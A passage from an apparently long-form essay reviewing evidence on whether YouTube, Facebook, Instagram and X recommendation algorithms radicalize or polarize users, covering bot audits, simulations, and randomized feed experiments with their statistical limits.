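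Extreme viewing depends jointly on what the recommender offers and what the viewer wants, so the eager viewer's 35.7% can't be divided cleanly between them, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. If YouTube takes the extreme video off the page, the figure drops to zero, which would make the recommender responsible for all 35.7 points. If the viewer becomes as indifferent as the bot, it drops to 10%, which would make the viewer's taste responsible for 25.7 points. Together, the two contributions add up to 61.4 points, well over the 35.7 to be explained.

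The effect of changing the recommender also depends on the viewer. A second extreme video adds about 20 percentage points for the eager viewer but little more than 1 point for the reluctant viewer.

The zeros in the last column apply only to this page. An eager viewer who finds nothing extreme there can open a subscription or follow a link from another site, as many viewers did in the panel that Chen and colleagues studied. The reluctant viewer probably won't do either. Removing the video might therefore eliminate the reluctant viewer's small amount of extreme viewing while barely reducing the eager viewer's.

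### The amplification paradox

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulates users who choose by this same rule. The paradox is the apparent conflict between audits and browsing records. Horta Ribeiro also led the 2019 audit of YouTube comments and recommendations.

The simulation has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 items in five topics: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each topic appeals most to users whose politics are close to it, and the appeal of more extreme topics is concentrated among fewer users.

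The recommender is a collaborative filter, which suggests what similar users have already chosen. To score item $j$ for user $i$, it finds the ten users $k$ whose records most resemble this user's and calculates a weighted share of them who consumed the item:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k \cos(s_i, s_k)\, s_{kj}}{\sum_k \cos(s_i, s_k)}$$

Here $s_{kj}$ is 1 if user $k$ has consumed the item and 0 otherwise, and $\cos(s_i, s_k)$ measures how similar the two users' records are. If all ten neighbours are equally similar and four of them have watched a video, its score is 0.4. Like the engagement formula on X, the calculation has no political term. The recommender offers the user 20 unseen items at a time.

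The researchers first let all 600 users choose according to their tastes, about 60 times each on average, which filled the recommender's records. They then picked users at random, replaced each one's record with a single item and let the user start again.

In the first simulation these users clicked at random, like the bots in many audits. Wherever they started, the recommender offered them more and more far-left and far-right items. For those who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so their share was close to chance at the first step and about a third above chance at the twentieth.

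In the second simulation, users chose according to their tastes, starting with an item from their favourite topic. Those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items. Those who started on the far right did not see or choose substantially more far-right items than the random clickers had.

The researchers measured the recommender's amplification of a topic by comparing what each user consumed with what that user would consume by choosing freely from the whole catalogue. If a user would pick left-wing items 25% of the time when choosing freely but picks them 50% of the time with the recommender, the recommender has amplified left-wing content for that user. Among users with real tastes, consumption of extreme items never exceeded this baseline for any starting group, and on average it fell below it. The same recommender led users who clicked at random toward the extremes.

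I think the word "deamplified" depends on a baseline in which viewers choose from the whole catalogue, which nobody can do. Someone who would love an obscure far-right channel but has never heard of it watches it in the baseline as often as he would like. Munger and Phillips argued that matching such people with such videos is one of the main things YouTube does, but the baseline assumes this matching happens without a recommender. Compared with a baseline in which he had to find the channel himself, the same recommender might well amplify it.

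Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof" because it shows that at least one simple model with reasonable settings can produce both sets of findings. They did not test how the results change with other settings. They also stress that the pattern depends on how niche a topic is, not how extreme it is, so it could also appear with videos about Japanese carpentry.

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports tests of standard recommendation algorithms on two datasets of items with content warnings, for things such as gore and pornography. Personalized algorithms amplified such items least in both datasets, and in one of them a personalized algorithm recommended fewer on average than users' own histories contained. A list of the most popular items amplified them most in one dataset, and random recommendations did in the other.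 The tests did not use live platforms, where recommendations affect what users do next.

### Bots that replay real viewing histories

Hosseinmardi and colleagues made the comparison on YouTube itself, using counterfactual bots they ran in early 2023. They started with 87,988 people whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They then took sequences of 120 consecutive videos from the records of the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos.

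They classified each sequence by its first 60 videos only, so no sequence entered the far-right group because of what the person watched later. They chose 125 sequences, 32 almost entirely centrist and 93 far-right, and divided the far-right ones into low, medium and high consumption. Heavy far-right viewers are so rare that only 17 sequences qualified for the high group, and the researchers used all of them.

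For each sequence, four bots signed in to separate Google accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order. They watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes. After that, the control bot watched the person's next 60 videos. The second bot always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third took a random one of the first 30 there, and the fourth took a random one of the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this up to three times per sequence, because even identical accounts don't get identical recommendations.

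Every video got its channel's partisan score. The average score was zero and the standard deviation was 0.08. Videos within 0.08 of zero counted as centrist, those from 0.08 to 0.16 as right, and anything higher as far right. The gap between the two bots is the score of the control bot's video minus that of the recommendation-following bot's video. If the bots copied the history of a right-leaning person, a positive gap means that the person's own viewing was further right than what the recommender supplied.

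All three recommendation-following bots ended up with less partisan viewing than the control, and the gap grew with the partisanship of the person they had copied. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report in their preprint that the effect size for centrists was below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. They also fitted a regression that predicts the gap from the contents of the first 60 videos. The last column below multiplies the regression's far-right coefficient by 30 to compare someone who had watched 30 far-right videos with someone who had watched none but was otherwise the same in the model.

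| Bot's rule after the first 60 videos | Constant | Extra gap per far-right video in the first 60 | Extra gap for 30 such videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top sidebar suggestion | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Random sidebar suggestion | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Random homepage suggestion | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

The published coefficients have only three decimal places, so the last column is rough. It suggests that the gap is about one standard deviation wider for a heavy far-right viewer, roughly the distance from the middle of the scale to the edge of the "right" category. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the positive constants as confirmation that recommendations have a moderating effect. But a constant is the predicted gap for someone who watched no centre, right or far-right videos, and almost nobody in this sample fits that description. The fact that the gap grows with far-right viewing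 is better evidence.

The regression explains only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap, so it predicts the gap poorly for any particular video. The gap stayed the same size over the 60 videos, which means the recommendations were not drifting toward the extremes relative to the person's own viewing. The researchers found similar results for people who watched mostly far-left content, and also after subscribing the bots that copied the 17 heaviest far-right histories to their three most visited channels. The subscription test matters because the panel evidence suggested that subscriptions were a main route to extreme videos.

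In the 2021 panel study, people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them, either because their tastes were changing or because the recommender was overreacting to the burst. The 2024 researchers used the bots to help distinguish these explanations, looking at sequences in which two, three or four of the last six shared videos were far-right. After most of these bursts, people went on to watch more partisan videos than the recommender gave the bots, and the gap was wider than usual. This fits a change in taste better than an overreaction by the recommender.

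Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations play, if anything, a moderating role. This conclusion depends on their control bot. They describe the missing counterfactual as what a user would have viewed without recommendations, but the bot follows what a real person watched on YouTube with recommendations on the page. In the sidebar example, the eager viewer clicks on the extreme video 36% of the time and the random bot 10%. Under this method, the 26-point gap counts as the viewer's preference and the recommender counts as moderating. But the viewer could click on the video only because the recommender put it there, so a recommender can count as moderating even if it supplies every extreme video a person watches.

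The study does give good evidence on a narrower point, that in 2023 people would not, on average, have seen more extreme videos if they had stopped choosing and let YouTube choose for them. This is evidence against the version of the algorithm-driven account in which YouTube pushes people beyond what they want. The study does not show how much less time the heavy viewers would have spent on extreme videos if YouTube had recommended none.

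### How quickly recommendations adjust

In a second experiment, the researchers simulated someone who stops watching far-right videos. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 viewing histories heavy in far-right videos, then switched to the history of a randomly chosen centrist. The researchers defined the recommender's "forgetting time" as the number of videos it took for the far-right recommendations to fade.

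Sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from those a centrist would get after about 30 videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar between the 30th and 40th video after the switch, whether the bot had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. Homepage recommendations were initially less partisan but adjusted more slowly. They became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos remained after 90, and the decline was slower for bots with the longer far-right history. In *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, a University of Pennsylvania article, Reissman and Gardiner report that Hosseinmardi attributes the difference to the homepage catering more to a person's preferences, while the sidebar depends more on the video that is playing.

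Thirty videos is not long for a person who wants to stop, but the bots in this test switched completely, watching whatever the centrist had watched and ignoring the far-right videos still on the homepage. A person trying to quit who still finds those videos five times as appealing as the others would click on some of them, and the recommender would register each click as continued interest.

The replay also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube's recommender may respond differently to someone who watches at that speed. The researchers do not think this altered the results much, but they cannot rule it out.

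### Real people following assigned rules

Bots copy a person's viewing history but not the rest of what YouTube knows about that person. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues avoided this problem in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026) by studying people on their own accounts. The data are from fall 2020, after YouTube's 2019 changes but several years before the paper came out.

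The researchers recruited 1,639 YouTube users in the United States, who installed a browser plug-in that recorded their recommendations. Each participant began with one of 24 videos, chosen at random from a set balanced between political and non-political topics and across ideologies. In the "preference" condition, participants clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most. In the "audit" condition, they followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the second recommendation. The rule removes personal choice, so when two people follow the same rule from the same video, any difference in their recommendations comes from chance or from how the recommender responds to their accounts.

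Among participants who chose videos by preference, Republicans saw somewhat more conservative recommendations than others did, but this difference disappeared among participants who followed set rules. Brown and colleagues conclude that users' own behaviour is the main cause of the mild echo chambers on YouTube.

This differs from the team's earlier conclusion. *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, a 2022 working paper by Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, reported that the recommender itself pushed people into mild echo chambers. In that analysis, 527 people followed rules for 20 steps, and by the end liberals and conservatives were receiving slightly different videos. The published paper has a larger sample and compares Republicans with everyone else, rather than comparing people by the ideology they reported. Either change might explain the different result. The effect is small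 in both versions, and I wouldn't put much weight on whether it is exactly zero.

The earlier analysis also produced a widely cited figure for rabbit holes. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, an article by the research team, reports that 14 of the 527 participants, or about 3%, ended up in one. The team inspected each person's path by eye and counted a rabbit hole if the recommendations were more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all recommendations in the study and had a variance below 0.4 on a scale from −2 to +2. This means a standard deviation below about 0.63, or roughly a sixth of the scale's length.

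The first condition is relative, so some recommendations will always lie beyond the 95% mark, however mild the whole collection is. If every recommendation moved outward together, the mark would move with them. Every participant also had to accept 20 recommendations by a rule that ignored what they liked, so the figure doesn't estimate how many YouTube users fall into rabbit holes. It is closer in kind to the bot's 10% in the sidebar example than to the 1.1% or the 36%. Some participants would have stopped watching if they had been free to choose, and a few might have gone further.

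The meaning of "rabbit hole" also changed between the two versions. In 2022 it meant a path that ended in extreme content, and the team found few. In the 2026 paper a "content rabbit hole" is a path on which YouTube keeps recommending videos similar to the current one, and the team found strong evidence of these in both conditions. The paper's term for recommendations that become both narrower and more extreme is "radicalization pathway", and the team found no evidence of these on average. Someone comparing only the abstracts could easily think the researchers had reversed their finding on rabbit holes.

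The two most recent videos had the most influence on what YouTube recommended next. This is consistent with the bot experiment, where the sidebar adjusted quickly, even though that experiment used bots in 2023 and this study used real accounts in 2020.

### The move toward moderately conservative videos

Brown and colleagues also found that the longer participants followed YouTube's recommendations, the more they were moved toward moderately conservative videos and a narrower range of ideologies, whatever their own politics. The team wrote for Brookings that the conservative shift was not large, but was much larger than the difference between what liberals and conservatives saw.

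A drift toward moderately conservative videos could be consistent with the moderating effect that Hosseinmardi and colleagues found. These videos are more moderate than what a far-right viewer usually watches and further right than what a liberal usually watches, so if everyone drifts toward them, the recommender moderates the far-right viewer and moves the liberal to the right. The bot study did not find the same drift among centrists, whose recommendations stayed close to neutral, though the two teams studied different years and used different scales.

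A shift toward moderately conservative videos does not meet any of these studies' definitions of radicalization, but it would be a political effect on a very large number of people if it changed their beliefs. Brown and colleagues did not measure beliefs, and they could not say why the shift occurred. YouTube's library might contain more conservative videos, or the recommender might favour them from a balanced library. The NESS's *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post about the published paper, reports that the researchers also suggested conservative videos may draw more views, watch time or likes. If that is the reason, the shift is a by-product of engagement optimization and did not require anyone to intend it.

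Participants in the preference condition had more freedom than those following rules, but they still had to click on a recommendation at every step of a single session. Outside the study, they could have searched for something or closed the browser. They were also a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), so the share who watch a lot of extreme content may differ from the share among YouTube users.

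### Slow changes in taste, new users and other platforms

None of these designs tests whether recommendations change what people want over months or years. The simulated users had fixed tastes, the bots had none, and Brown and colleagues observed only one session. Suppose an indifferent viewer, who gives extreme videos a weight of 1, watches so many suggested ones over two years that the weight rises to 5. If the sidebar stays the same, the viewer's chance of clicking on the extreme video rises from 10% to 36%. An auditor using a bot that clicks at random would record 10% at both times. A researcher who later replayed the viewer's history with counterfactual bots would find a 26-point gap and correctly attribute it to the viewer's preference, even though the recommender had created that preference.

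Heavy far-right viewers in 2021 and 2022 wanted more partisan videos than YouTube offered them, but this does not show where they got those tastes. To test whether a recommender creates such tastes, researchers would have to give similar people different recommenders, follow them for a long time, and repeatedly ask what they believe and want to see.

The bot study also left out new users. It included only people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos on a desktop computer during the 15 months, which excluded more than 90% of the panelists who watched any. Someone like David Sherratt, who came to YouTube at fifteen for video game clips, would not have qualified in his first weeks, when he was perhaps easiest to influence.

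*Quand les algorithmes façonnent le débat politique* (We Demain, 2026) describes a study commissioned by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra that used 24 fictitious users aged 18 to 24 on Instagram, TikTok and X in France, Finland and Romania. Of the political posts shown to these accounts, 58% were right-wing, 26% left-wing and 16% centrist. Accounts set up to like only left-wing content were still shown more right-wing than left-wing posts. The study didn't compare the accounts with real young users, so it can't show how much of this content people that age would actually watch.

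The same applies to most of the evidence on TikTok. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323 audit experiments, all with sock puppets. The results from YouTube may not carry over to TikTok, which plays one video at a time and lets the viewer decide only how long to stay. The reluctant viewer in the sidebar example avoids the extreme video 99% of the time by clicking on something else. If one TikTok video in ten were extreme, the same viewer would see at least the first seconds of each extreme video before swiping away. Audits of TikTok should therefore come closer than audits of YouTube to recording what people see, though not necessarily what they watch to the end.

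Hosseinmardi and colleagues say others could use their method on many platforms. In a more direct test on X, researchers randomly assigned real users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and measured their political attitudes before and after, according to We Demain's *Algorithme de X*.

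## Randomized experiments on feeds and political attitudes

The seven-week test on X is one of a few studies in which researchers randomly assigned people to feeds and then asked about their politics. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a recommender changes people's political views.

### What random assignment adds

Random assignment lets researchers estimate how a group would have responded to a different feed. Suppose they flip a coin for each of 10,000 users to decide which of two feeds that user gets. The two groups will then be alike on average in their politics, their curiosity and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers to a later survey differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference. This difference is an average over all participants, so researchers still can't tell how the other feed would have affected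 any one person.

Some participants go back to their old feed. Excluding them could bias the comparison, because people who dislike a feed enough to abandon it may also have different politics. Researchers therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in average outcomes between everyone assigned to one feed and everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they used it. If a feed raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among people who use it, and a fifth of those assigned to it never do, the intention-to-treat effect is 8 points.

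Surveys use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, and an effect of 0.03 to the 51st.

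An experiment can easily miss an effect that small. With $N$ people split evenly between two feeds, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about $2/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations. By the usual conventions, which accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of catching a real effect, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. The smallest reliably detectable effect is therefore roughly

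$$d_{\min} \approx \frac{5.6}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is about 0.18 standard deviations with 1,000 people and about 0.028 with 40,000. Asking participants the same questions before the experiment makes the estimate more precise, while weighting the sample to resemble the population makes it less precise.

### A chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram

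Andrew Guess of Princeton and Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford led the largest experiment of this kind, part of a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. However, Meta's researchers were still co-authors, and the company ran the experiment on its own systems.

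In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the default ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one for a random subset of participants from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Princeton SPIA (2023) puts the sample at 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had agreed to take part.

People on the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms each day than people who kept the algorithmic feed. The chronological group spent 37% more time there than the average US monthly user and the algorithmic group 73% more, so the participants were unusually heavy users. Some of that lost time went to other recommenders. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people on the chronological feed used TikTok 36% more and YouTube 20% more, so the experiment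 did not compare engagement ranking with no engagement ranking.

What people saw changed too. The table applies the reported relative changes to the average shares.

| Type of post | Share of feeds on average | Change with chronological feed | Implied new share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Facebook, from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
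| Facebook, uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Instagram, political | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| Instagram, from untrustworthy sources | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |

Facebook's algorithmic feed showed users less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, but more insults. Like-minded sources made up 53.7% of the algorithmic feed and 48.1% of the chronological one. Switching to a chronological feed therefore changes several things at once, some of which might calm a person's politics and some of which might inflame them.

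The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other), polarization over issues, political knowledge or self-reported turnout. Tom Cunningham, an economist who posts as tecunningham (2023), collected the numbers behind these findings, which the papers' abstracts left out. The estimate for affective polarization fell within a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03 standard deviations. The formula above gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.037 for 23,000 people, close to the 0.032 that Guess and colleagues calculated. Any average effect of the switch was therefore very small.

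Other experiments in the same partnership changed different parts of the feed. Removing all reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It also reduced people's news knowledge by 0.07 standard deviations, but did not detectably change polarization. A third team cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change on eight attitude measures chosen in advance. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which the partnership published in May 2026, reports no detectable effects from removing political ads for six weeks.

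### Emergency measures in the comparison group

In September 2024, Science published a letter objecting to the chronological-feed experiment, which had appeared in the same journal. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was running at the time, which changed partway through. Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes.

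To estimate how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counts views of news links from over a thousand outlets. After 3 November 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24%, and it stayed lower until the following March. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been about 3.4% without them instead of 2.6%, or about 22% below the chronological feed's share. On that assumption, roughly half of the algorithm's apparent advantage came from measures that Facebook later withdrew.

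That probably gives the objection too much weight, because the measures began about six weeks into a thirteen-week experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined untrustworthy sources differently, and that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

Only some details of the measures are public. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, draws on a leaked memo that he co-wrote for the House committee investigating the January 6th attack. The memo describes 12 of the 63 measures. Facebook demoted posts that its software suspected of hate speech or incitement, in proportion to the software's confidence. It also demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud and publishers with low scores for news quality. Facebook rolled back the keyword measure on 30 November and others in December, then reinstated them after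 6 January. The comparison group's feed may therefore have changed more than once during the experiment.

According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers replied that their results were always relative to the algorithm in use at the time and that their overall conclusions stood. They said their paper had warned that changes to the algorithm could affect how the results were interpreted. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the research team had not discussed them widely.

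The objection seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, but it does less to undermine the null results on attitudes. Cunningham notes that participants answered the attitude questions after about a month and a half on average, in early November, so most of the exposure that could have shaped their answers came before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. But he also thinks Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiment. A feed with quality controls added by hand is a poor test of the radicalization claim, which is about ranking by engagement alone.

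### Small effects and large totals

Cunningham's main objection is that the experimental treatments were too small to test whether social media polarized the United States. Affective polarization there grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. The experiments changed the share of political content by about 15% for six weeks, and only for individual participants, whose friends kept their algorithmic feeds and went on posting and sharing as before. Ranking may also influence what people post, which an experiment on readers cannot measure.

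He guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. Multiplying 0.03, the edge of the confidence interval, by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. He considers the results consistent with social media having caused all of the growth in polarization. That seems too strong, since 0.6 is about half of the 1.1 standard deviations by which polarization grew over the 40 years. But the multiplier is a rough judgement, and social media existed for only part of that period.

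Cunningham doesn't believe that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media arrived, it grew fastest between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to be online, and several other countries with social media show no similar rise. He argues that this older evidence should carry more weight than the experiments.

A later paper from the Meta partnership examined the heavily exposed minority that an average can hide. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) studied sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu describes the results in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. But about 23% of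 users received nearly 80% of this material, and it made up roughly 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% saw from pages and groups.

The researchers removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months, which cut exposure in those feeds by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes, including belief in false claims and polarization, changed on either platform. The heaviest consumers of these sources showed no effect either, though the estimates for them are less precise.

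Rizoiu considers the study good science but has reservations about how people will use it. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a day in the average Facebook user's feed. A source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers flagged it twice, so anything they missed stayed in the feed. The experiment also ran during the break-glass period, when the comparison group's feed already had less untrustworthy content than usual.

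### Choosing the recommendations

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of an unknown comparison algorithm by building their own platform. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an interface that imitated YouTube's. Participants chose what to watch, but the researchers controlled how slanted the suggestions were.

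The recommendations changed what people watched. The evidence for this is cleaner than any browsing log can provide, because suggestions were assigned at random rather than based on the viewer's history. The extra slanted viewing did not detectably polarize people's opinions.

Liu and colleagues caution that the exposure was short and that academic experiments of a feasible size cannot detect small effects. If the four experiments were equal in size, each had about 2,250 people, and the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.12 standard deviations. An effect that size would matter a great deal if it held for everyone who uses YouTube. The result is good evidence against a strong and rapid effect, such as an evening of slanted suggestions changing someone's views, but it does not rule out slow persuasion.

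### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most of the Meta studies took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In 2023, X let users choose between its default algorithmic feed, For You, and its chronological feed, Following. The researchers recruited US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and randomly assigned them to one of the two. They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September. X was not involved in the study.

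Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed. Comparing those who stayed on it with those who moved to the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, and comparing those who stayed on it with those who moved to the chronological feed gives the effect of turning the algorithm off.

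| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

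Turning the algorithm on shifted policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points toward issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and views of the Trump investigations by 5.5 points, both in a conservative direction. Opinions of Ukrainian President Zelensky shifted by 7.4 points. The effect on an index combining all the questions on policy and current events was 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither partisanship nor affective polarization changed in either experiment, and those estimates were precise.

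Turning the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. The combined index moved 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The reported P-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a shift of 0.12 back toward liberal positions. This is therefore real evidence that turning the algorithm on and turning it off have asymmetric effects, not just a case of one result reaching statistical significance while the other narrowly missed.

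### Accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants agreed to run a browser extension that collected 100 posts from each of their two feeds. The share of posts by political activists was 5.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed, and the share by news organizations was 15.5 points lower. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. People who turned the algorithm on then followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but those who turned it off did not unfollow any particular kind of account.

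Suppose a woman joins X, and the For You feed shows her a conservative activist, whom she follows. Two years later, researchers move her to the Following feed, which still shows her the activist's posts. The experiment has removed the algorithm but not its effect on which accounts she follows.

The researchers checked this by working out what participants' chronological feeds contained after the experiment. Among people who had turned the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. Switching the algorithm off produced no such change. This evidence comes from small groups, and the lists of followed accounts cover only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed.

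If the mechanism is right, the lack of change in the Meta results is compatible with Facebook's algorithm having either no effect or a lasting one. By 2020, the algorithm had spent years suggesting groups and pages to users and influencing which friends they heard from. Removing it for three months tests whether those effects wear off quickly. Chen and colleagues' subscription data have the same limitation.

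The table also shows that after seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. If the effect kept building for years, the long-term users should have been further to the right. This counts somewhat against multiplying short-run effects by 10 or 20 to estimate long-run ones, but people were not randomly assigned to their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

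That same difference could also explain the asymmetry. Users had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who had done so were older, more often white and more educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry. But people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react to one differently, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

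They find further support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which would remove the followed accounts along with the algorithm. One from 2018 reported less political polarization, but Cunningham disputes how people read that result. The largest change was in how often participants remembered seeing news that helped them understand a party's point of view, and dropping that question halves the overall effect and makes it statistically insignificant. Neither of the experiment's two measures of affective polarization changed significantly. A similar experiment in 2020 found a drop in support for Trump that missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

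### How far to trust the X result

The group that turned the algorithm on is much smaller than the Meta samples, and several of its main P-values are near 0.02. A P-value of 0.02 means that if the feed had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifty. Gauthier and colleagues tested seven composite outcomes, so a strict correction would require a P-value below about 0.007. The combined index meets that threshold (P = 0.004), but the measure of policy priorities does not (P = 0.016). The 4.7-point shift in priorities has a confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points, so its direction is more certain than its size.

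Compliance is a smaller worry. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those whose settings the researchers could check had done so. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% versus 20.9%), but the researchers report that accounting for this did not change their conclusions.

The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. As with the eager viewer in the sidebar example, people mostly moved further in a direction they already leaned, or at least did not oppose.

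The experiment measured how the feed affected people and cannot show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, so it leaves open whether this was blind optimization. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, as one would expect of a system that ranks by engagement. If conservative activists drew more reactions, such a system would promote them without anyone at X wanting it to. But Elon Musk had owned the company since late 2022, and Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the owner's preferences. They also cite an earlier study that found the algorithm favouring right-wing posts under the previous management, so Musk cannot be the whole explanation.

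### Moving hostile posts up and down

The experiments so far replaced one feed with another, which changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed one kind of post within X's own feed, in an experiment described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024 preprint; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed before it appeared and sent it to a server. There a language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

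In July and August 2024, 1,256 self-identified Democrats and Republicans completed the experiment. After three days with unaltered feeds, the intervention ran for a week. In one version, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen half, reducing their exposure to such posts by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own side, raising exposure by 23%.

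The day after it ended, participants rated how warmly they felt toward people in the opposing party, from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Change in warmth toward the other party | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. They didn't survey the participants again later, so whether the change lasted is unknown. Participants' anger and sadness rose and fell with the hostile posts while they were scrolling, but were back to normal in the final survey.

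Both intervals come close to zero, so the sizes are uncertain. Removing 91% of hostile posts and adding 23% had nearly equal and opposite effects, although the removal was about four times as large a change. This may be because posts from a person's own side do more harm than the typical hostile post, or because the estimates are noisy.

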